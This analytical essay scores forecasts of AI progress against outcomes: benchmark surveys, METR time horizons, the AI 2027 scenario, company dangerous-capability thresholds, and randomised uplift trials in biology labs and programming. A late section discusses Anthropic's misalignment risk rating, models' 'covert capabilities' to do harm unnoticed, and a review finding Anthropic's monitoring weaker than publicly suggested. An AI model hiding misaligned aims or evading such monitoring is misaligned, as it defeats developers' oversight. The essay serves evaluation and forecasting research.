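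The final answer depends partly on what METR has time to measure. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and after the May update METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a figure. In November METR changed the test, an update reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and tasks that are more open-ended. Comparing a spring forecast with a figure from the new tasks will therefore mix progress in AI with the effect of changing the tasks.

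Two rough calculations suggest where the old measure would stand. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months. At that rate, a horizon of 3.1 hours in early May would pass 3.5 hours within a month and reach about 12 hours by the end of December. The other calculation uses a general index of AI capability to predict time horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the length of task that AI completes at 80% success at 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. It cites index-based estimates that are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure, or roughly 6 to 9 hours. Neither calculation is a measurement, but both suggest that LEAP's medians are too low, probably by half or more.

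Naam's main point about the 16- and nine-minute figures is that the models manage far shorter tasks on the messy work researchers at the two companies give them than on METR's test. A panel that underestimated the models' results on the test might have overestimated their performance on this work if it had been asked to forecast it.

### People who expected fast progress

Many participants in these contests expected AI to develop slowly. Enthusiasts' forecasts are a better check on whether everyone is biased in the same direction. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people, mostly recruited through X and its own newsletter, about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation.

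About three-quarters of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030, whereas the combined forecast of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave it a 50% chance by 2047. If people who expect HLMI soon also tend to expect too much of each year's models, these respondents' forecasts of benchmark scores should have been too high.

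The forecasters predicted scores on five tests. RE-Bench contains open-ended machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 matches a standard set by human experts. SWE-Bench Verified contains real software bugs to fix, and Cybench contains cybersecurity challenges. OSWorld contains simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems.

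Respondents could also give ranges meant to have an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five tests, about 81% of the 684 ranges contained the result, close to the 80% that perfect calibration would give. Luck could explain much of this agreement, because the ranges covered only five results. Epoch AI also later corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which may change the 81% figure slightly.

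Respondents forecast revenue much less accurately. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the actual figure. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A December figure would have been about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold from that level, while the high end of what respondents tended to assume was a tripling. Epoch AI calculates that a tripling from the December figure would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

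They made the opposite mistake about public opinion. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological advance as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%. The result was about 0.6%. (The survey also asked about OpenAI's own ratings of dangerous capabilities, where the forecasts had a mixed record.)

### Actual gain divided by forecast gain

Epoch AI judges the median forecasts for the five tests mostly right. To see whether they lean at all, divide the gain that happened by the gain that forecasters expected:

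ratio = (result − starting score) ÷ (forecast − starting score)

A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exactly right. A ratio above 1 means forecasters expected too little progress, and a ratio below 1 means they expected too much. The ratio makes forecasts comparable across tests with different scales.

| Test | Start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Natural log of ratio |
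|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.058 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 33.0 | 25.9 | 0.78 | −0.242 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 27.0 | 47.0 | 1.74 | 0.554 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 35.5 | 48.1 | 1.35 | 0.304 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 38.0 | 38.7 | 1.02 | 0.018 |

The geometric mean is the right average here because a ratio of 2 on one test and ½ on another should cancel. The natural logarithms of the five ratios add up to 0.692 and average 0.138, so the geometric mean is e^0.138, or 1.15. On average, progress was about 15% greater than the median forecasts.

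Five tests could give 1.15 by chance even if the forecasts were unbiased. The standard deviation of the five logarithms is 0.30, and dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 0.135. Their average, 0.138, is therefore about one standard error from zero, the value expected with no bias. A 95% confidence interval, using the t-distribution for five observations, runs from 0.79 to 1.67, so the forecasters may have expected anything from somewhat too much progress to far too little.

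The starting scores are open to dispute. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, and o3 immediately raised the best scores on three of the tests. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the people on the leaderboard had answered before o3 and 275 afterwards. For the later group the fairer starting scores are 0.61 on RE-Bench, 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath:

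| Test | Forecast gain from updated start | Actual gain | Ratio | Natural log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.49 | 0.52 | 1.06 | 0.059 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 16.3 | 9.2 | 0.56 | −0.572 |
| Cybench | 27.0 | 47.0 | 1.74 | 0.554 |
| OSWorld | 35.5 | 48.1 | 1.35 | 0.304 |
| FrontierMath | 16.0 | 16.7 | 1.04 | 0.043 |

The average logarithm is now 0.078 and the geometric mean is 1.08. The standard error grows to 0.19 because SWE-Bench Verified has moved further from the other tests. The average is therefore less than half a standard error from zero, which would mean no bias. These standard errors are too small because they treat the tests as independent, and Epoch AI notes that scores on them tend to rise together.

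The same ratio for the 2021 contest is 1.8 on MMLU and 7.2 on MATH. The two contests differ in both the year and the kind of person who took part, so we can't tell from the change in the ratios whether forecasters learned or AI Digest found more optimistic ones.

Cybench accounts for most of the remaining bias. Without it, the first geometric mean falls to 1.04. Based on the reasons respondents gave, Epoch AI suspects that some of them didn't extend the existing trend, and that others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The second mistake was about companies' behaviour much more than AI's abilities. Respondents had better reasons for forecasting too high on SWE-Bench Verified. They argued that companies were optimising their models for that test and that scores tend to climb fast once they start rising. Epoch AI thinks they were broadly right and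 finds it slightly puzzling that scores stopped near 81%.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. The median forecast was about 30% below the result among those who answered before o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered after it. Pooling the two groups offset these errors and produced a forecast of 40%. In May 2025, Epoch AI's own analyst had expected the score to clearly exceed 50%, and later attributed the error partly to reading too much into o3.

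Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted scores on the five tests about as accurately as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The AI Futures Project remarks that because forecasters were about right on the tests, one would "naively" conclude that HLMI is on track for 2030, their median date. The word "naively" is warranted, because if people with early and late HLMI dates predict next year's scores equally well, the scores are little help in deciding which dates to believe. Two people can also expect the same scores but disagree about HLMI if one of them thinks the tests are a poor proxy for it.

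### AI 2027 and its pace

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Few forecasts detailed enough to check predicted faster progress. The project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction it calculated a pace, where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

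The estimated pace of progress relative to the scenario depends on how one combines 15 predictions, seven of which concern computing power. The AI Futures Project averaged within categories first, so that computing power would not dominate, and got between 58% and 66%. Treating all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project had an interest in the result because it was grading its own predictions, but it chose the less flattering method. Every method puts the pace below 100%, which means the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025.

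Progress on SWE-Bench Verified was much slower than in the scenario, where the best score rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best score was 74.5%. This gives a ratio, as used above, of 0.19, a much worse overshoot than the survey's. The scenario's estimate of how much AI speeds up research on AI software was also too high. The AI Futures Project now estimates that the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the scenario's start, mainly because it has lowered its estimate for early 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

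Whether the project's forecast of time horizons looks accurate depends on whether results are compared with its model or with the graph it originally published. METR's 80% time horizon progressed at 1.04 times the pace of the central path in the project's April 2025 model for an *AI 2027* scenario. But the original graph contained an error and showed a steeper path, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that.

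The central path reaches a task length of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at 80% success by the end of 2026, ten times the roughly 12 hours that a doubling every four months would give. Naam calculates that the original scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks AI can do by more than a factor of 100. This is a fair warning against reading the path as a forecast about ordinary work, but Naam acknowledges that the forecasters were using METR's scale and had said that real tasks might differ from it a great deal.

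AI may have sped up research sooner than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. The scenario had AI speeding up research on AI software 1.9-fold by the end of 2026, but METR's best guess was that Anthropic was already improving its AI about twice as fast in October. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts this several months ahead of the scenario. However, the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes paces both well behind and well ahead of the scenario.

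The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt erred in both directions within about a year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours at 50% success by August. GPT-5, the newest model, reached about 2 hours 17 minutes, which was roughly eight months behind at that year's pace of one doubling every 135 days. For 2026, according to Zvi, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, and METR's central estimate was 2 times.

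### Forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026 the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019, a little under two doublings a year, gave somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra forecast a higher figure because recent progress might have been faster.

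Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. METR, where Cotra now works, had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Measured in doublings, more than half of the growth expected for the whole year had happened by February. Cotra didn't take this very noisy estimate literally and relied more on a count of solved tasks. The model solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people over eight hours. In the full post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

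The measured figure of 12 hours was still below Cotra's original forecast of 24. Cotra revised the forecast after a faster start than expected, which was sensible, but this corrected one forecast with another. The original forecast would also have been hard to check. From May, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so the test could not have distinguished 24 hours from 100.

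Cotra made ten other predictions in January and scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026). The predictions covered an easier and a harder task in each of five categories. Cotra gave each easier task about an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of the year, and each harder one about 20%. Cotra delegated much of the checking to two AI models.

| Category | Easier task (80%) | Status on 13 August | Harder task (20%) | Status on 13 August |
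|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
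| Making games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Done in spirit |

Cotra's impression was that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but a count of successes is less conclusive. The January probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). About 60% of the period had passed by 13 August, so about three were due if successes come at a steady rate. Only two had clearly occurred, a third fewer than expected. If the visual novel and the mathematics paper also count, the total is four, a third more than expected.

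Most of the doubt about the paper was about whether AI could explain its results well enough, rather than whether it could find them. The proofs that followed in the autumn make the mathematical half of that prediction look clearly too cautious. But AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding, which takes months of reliable dealings with caterers and guests. A single figure for how much faster AI is progressing than expected does not show this difference between tasks. Cotra adds that tasks chosen because they are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI.

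The State of AI Report, an annual review, provides a longer record, but its grades can't show whether forecasters tend to expect too much or too little progress. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 (48%) as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Half credit for the partial hits raises the success rate to 57%. Without a probability for each prediction, nobody can tell whether 48% is better or worse than the forecasters should have expected. A miss may mean that they expected too much or that something else happened instead. AI Digest's second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026, will be more informative because it again asked for numbers on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. Once the year ends, its organisers can work out whether each forecast was too high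 or too low.

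## Forecasts of dangerous-capability thresholds

Forecasts of dangerous capabilities are harder to check than forecasts of benchmark scores, because the outcome is often an announcement by the company that built the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers publish safety frameworks, which list the capabilities they consider dangerous and what they plan to do when a model has them. Someone who forecasts when a model will reach a level in one of these frameworks is predicting both what the model will be able to do and what the company will decide.

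### How companies declare a level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each of the three areas the company tracks. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, towards creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat (one of two routes) |
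| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack |
| AI self-improvement | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown for example by a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

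OpenAI has to infer from tests whether a model has reached one of these levels, because the levels are not defined as test scores. Staff choose "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached the level, or ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The company describes this as "holistic judgment", so no score determines the decision automatically.

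The procedure could lead OpenAI to declare a level too late or too early. If the automated scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may stop there, in which case a test that understates the model's ability will delay the declaration. But OpenAI also treats the best performance its testers can get from a model as a lower bound on what users might later achieve, which is a reason to declare a level early.

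The written thresholds are also vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the High level in biology could mean helping 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. A model might satisfy one reading years before the other, so two forecasters who agree completely about AI progress could forecast very different dates for reaching the threshold.

Different tests of the same model can also give conflicting results. In November 2026 OpenAI declared GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in the other two areas. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's High-level biology tests. Of two outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found some gains and some losses.

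Anthropic relies more on written argument. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it plans to publish a report every three to six months that argues for a rating of each major risk, such as "very low" or "low". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy's main design principle is flexibility, and the company can change the contents at any time. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anyone who forecast when Anthropic would cross the old thresholds would need to ask which version counts. Judgement also matters more than before, because models now score near the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

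### The 2025 biosecurity forecasts

The clearest wrong forecast of a dangerous capability comes from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 78% of the experts had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

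Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again under thirteen scenarios about what AI could do in early 2026. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% in the scenario where AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has questions about troubleshooting experiments. Some other scenarios raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the superforecasters' answers were much like the experts'.

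Most participants expected AI to reach each level between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent expected it to match the virologists after 2030. The institute then tested existing models with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025, so the median forecast was about five years or more too late. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached a second level, on long written questions about biological threats.

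The risk estimates give a rough idea of how surprised the median expert should have been. A forecast with no conditions is a weighted average of the forecasts with and without the capability:

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × (risk without the capability)

The experts' median forecasts put the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matched the virologists by early 2026. The risk without a match can't be below zero, so these figures imply at most a 20% chance of a match (0.3 ÷ 1.5). If the risk without a match was 0.2%, the implied chance was about 8%. The result therefore favours, by at least 5 to 1, a rival forecaster who was certain of a match. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures are medians and perhaps no single expert held both views.

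That is fairly strong evidence that forecasts for this test were too late, but it doesn't extend to all thirteen scenarios. Because of the censoring problem, errors can so far be seen only for levels that AI reached earlier than forecast. The VCT is also a proxy for the capability that worries biosecurity experts, and a high score doesn't prove that AI gives novices dangerous help. In a later laboratory trial, novices with mid-2025 models did not do significantly better overall than novices without them.

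Nobody can score the 1.5% estimate in the same way. AI has met the condition, so researchers can compare the estimate with what happens in 2028, but the result will probably not be useful. A year without such an epidemic favours a forecast of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by only 0.997 ÷ 0.985, or about 1.012 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 would take roughly 250 such years. An epidemic would favour the higher forecast by 5 to 1, but even if the true risk were 1.5% a year, researchers would have to wait about 46 years for an even chance of seeing one.

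Even a very long record wouldn't show that AI had caused the difference, because that would require knowing what would have happened in the same years without the capability. The experts may not have been estimating a causal effect anyway. If AI matches top virologists by early 2026, it has probably improved at many other things too, and an expert could reasonably raise the risk estimate for that reason.

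The study's most encouraging result is equally hard to check. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI gave half of non-experts a specified laboratory ability. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also adopted stronger safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The forecast of the VCT date was wrong, but its accuracy is little evidence for or against these figures, which may still be sensible guides to policy.

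The late date affects how planners should use the study. An expert who gave 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passed the test should move to about 1.5% on learning that it had passed, unless something else has changed. A planner who kept using 0.3% would be relying on a forecast of slow progress that had already proved wrong.

### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

In AI Digest's survey, whose benchmark forecasts were roughly accurate, respondents also gave the probability that OpenAI would raise each of four risk levels during 2025 under the framework it published in 2023. The forecasts and outcomes come from Epoch AI, and the Brier scores are calculated from them.

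| Risk area | Change | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The three scores average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The probabilities averaged 52% and all three events happened, so the average signed error was −48 percentage points. Three questions are too few to establish a general tendency to expect too little, even with an error this large. The forecasts implied a 12% chance that all three events would happen if they were independent (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.65), and a 30% chance if they were as closely linked as possible.

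Biology accounts for most of the error. Epoch AI read respondents' reasons and found that many doubted AI could develop truly novel threats, which still seems right. But under OpenAI's 2023 text, a model could also reach "high" by giving meaningful help to people with basic training, and respondents underestimated that possibility. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met this condition. Some respondents also expected OpenAI to avoid reporting higher risks, but that can't explain much, because the same incentive applied to cybersecurity and autonomy, where the median forecasts were above 50%.

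The biosecurity study found the same kind of error with different people and a different outcome. Whether o3 matched the virologists did not depend on a company's announcement, so OpenAI's caution can't explain both results. The two results are still not independent evidence, because the same improvements in reasoning models probably caused both.

### What a declaration measures

A company may declare a capability level for a model before it knows that the model has reached it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and experts' views. OpenAI was still testing the model, but it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter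 security rules.

Such caution can be reasonable. Suppose missing a real danger costs M and taking unnecessary precautions costs C. A company that thinks the danger is present with probability p should act when

p × M > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C ÷ (C + M)

If M is nine times C, the company should act whenever the probability is above 10%. About nine in ten of the models it rated just above 10% would lack the capability. Anyone who treated the company's declarations as proof that the capability existed would date it too early and judge accurate forecasts to be too late.

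Safeguard requirements, by contrast, give developers a reason to delay declaring that a model has reached a threshold. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The August announcement is some evidence that this requirement doesn't always deter the company from making such declarations. By November it had gone further and said that GPT-6.2 Astra met the Critical level. One case can't show whether declarations are usually early or late.

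A rating can also change when no model has improved. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic gave a worse rating to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons in its August report, after disclosing an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a system that screens for dangerous content. A forecaster who had predicted a worse rating because models would get better at biology would have been correct about the rating but wrong about the cause.

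Companies sometimes remove the capability levels that forecasting questions depend on. In April 2025, while AI Digest's questions were still open, OpenAI rewrote the framework they used. It removed the "low" and "medium" levels, split model autonomy into three categories, and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. In biology, helping an expert develop a new threat had been enough for "high" in 2023, but now counted as "critical". If a model had first reached the old "medium" level in cybersecurity after the rewrite, there would have been no official level to settle the question.

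OpenAI dropped persuasion because it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). It also said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Neither reason implies that models had stopped becoming more persuasive. "Harmful manipulation" now appears among the risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its regulatory obligations.

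AI Digest was right not to score the persuasion forecast, since nobody learned what rating OpenAI would have given, but the omission affects the apparent bias. If OpenAI had kept the category and not raised the level, the average signed error would have been −26 points across all four questions, instead of −48 across the three scored ones. With so few questions, one change to a company's framework can account for almost half of the measured bias.

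Organisers could reduce this problem by asking separate questions about a model's score on a named test and about whether the company will declare that the model has crossed a threshold. A forecaster who got only the score right would then have misjudged how the company would act rather than how the model would perform.

### When low risk depends on limited capability

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. The rating rests on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (the abilities they would need to do harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

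In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

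The judgement therefore depends on the kind of estimate that the biosecurity experts got wrong. If reviewers trusted the safeguards, they could underestimate a model's ability and still be right that the risk was low. Without that trust, underestimating ability leads directly to underestimating risk. The judgement also goes out of date quickly, because developers train each new model to be more capable. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its own assessment, that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

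The review is informed opinion rather than a measurement of the models. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its later study of AI research at Anthropic, but readers could see less of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it did not want to help other developers move faster. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. After reading the results, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

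## Forecasts of how much AI helps people, tested in randomised trials

Nobody can observe uplift, the improvement that comes from access to AI, for one person and one task, because that would require seeing the same work done both with AI and without it. Comparing people who chose to use AI with people who didn't is misleading, because the groups probably differ in skill and in the kind of work they do. Random assignment removes this problem, as it did in the survey experiments on wording, so apart from chance

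uplift = average result with AI − average result without AI

A randomised trial gives the cleanest outcome for scoring a forecast of uplift. Forecasters predict the average results of the groups with and without AI, and the researchers then publish the actual averages. Scoring does not require a company to declare that a model has crossed a threshold or a reviewer to judge whether a general ability has arrived. However, the result applies only to the people, tasks and models in the trial. A small trial also measures the effect imprecisely, so a forecast can miss the published figure but be close to the true one.

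### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with biological laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. They worked alone over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model how to build a virus from a genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to use.

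The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

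Other results slightly favour AI. In the cell task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the group with AI was ahead at 21 of them. When they pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one, but the planned comparison could show very little because it included only nine successes in total.

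### What the forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict both success rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The trial's organisers had also assumed values for both rates when they decided how many people to recruit.

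A forecast for the group with AI can be wrong because the forecaster misjudged novices in general or because the forecaster misjudged what AI would add. Subtracting the forecast without AI from the forecast with AI separates the two errors:

| Forecaster | Without AI | With AI | Implied effect of AI | Error about novices | Error about the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | +15 points | +5.4 | +16.4 |
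| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points | +1.4 | +9.4 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points | +23.4 | +11.4 |
| Organisers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 points | +12.2 | +23.0 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | | |

(The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Subtracting medians is only approximate, since the median forecaster for one rate may not be the median forecaster for the other.)

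The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, but about two-thirds of their error came from misjudging how well novices would do without AI. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn. The virologists expected a smaller effect from AI than the median forecaster did. Superforecasters were nearly right about unaided novices, so almost all of their error came from misjudging the effect of AI.

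The forecasters' error about AI looks larger when its effect is measured in percentage points than when it is measured as a ratio. A rough 95% interval for the effect in points, calculated from the nine successes, runs from −10 to +7, and every forecast in the table lies outside it. As ratios, the forecasts range from 1.3 for virologists to 2.25 for the whole sample, and all of them lie inside the interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The two measures disagree because so few novices succeeded. If forecasters had known the true success rate without AI and still expected AI to multiply it by 2.25, they would have predicted a rate of about 15% with AI, an effect of 8 points instead of 15. Nearly half of the effect they predicted in points therefore came from overestimating how many novices would succeed without AI.

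The virologists' ratio is almost identical to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues' pooled model gives for the core tasks. That estimate has a range of 0.69 to 2.35, so the match doesn't show that virologists understood AI best.

The evidence that superforecasters did better than experts is also weak. None of the differences between forecaster groups was significant at the usual 5% level. The closest was the virologists' higher forecast for the trial group with AI (p = 0.065). The p-values for the difference between superforecasters and all the experts were 0.239 with AI and 0.727 without. Parry and colleagues also drew random resamples of the forecasters, and the order of the forecaster groups stayed the same in more than 75% of them. They call the order robust, which seems too strong. Since every forecaster group guessed too high, the one with the lowest forecasts was bound to look the most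 skilled, and one trial isn't enough to distinguish skill at judging AI from a habit of giving low numbers.

The organisers' optimism made the trial less informative. They recruited about 75 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect they had assumed. With so few successes, the chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds was about 36%.

### How they revised

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered a second one, having seen the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

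They revised their forecasts of the laboratory work much more. The median forecaster now expected 7% of the group with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial with newer models, and the middle half of the forecasts ran only from 6% to 7.5%. For a repeat in 2030, the median was 11%. They may have overcorrected, because four successes in 77 are compatible with a true success rate from about 2% to 13%, and the models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. If a 2026 repeat found a rate of 20%, the same people would have forecast too high and then too low within about a year.

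It also isn't clear how far the trial reflects what determined people could do outside it. One of its organisers, in a note for METR (2026), points out that such a trial measures the combination of the model's ability and the participants' skill at using it. Many participants may have been slow to learn, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to it. But people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at the cell task. The trial also left out parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where AI might help more or less than it did here. The organiser proposes running such trials every six months, and notes that four new frontier models came out during this one.

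### Experienced programmers

In the trial of software developers mentioned earlier, forecasters made a larger error about people who were already good at their work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the trial randomised tasks instead of people, each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers affected the comparison less.

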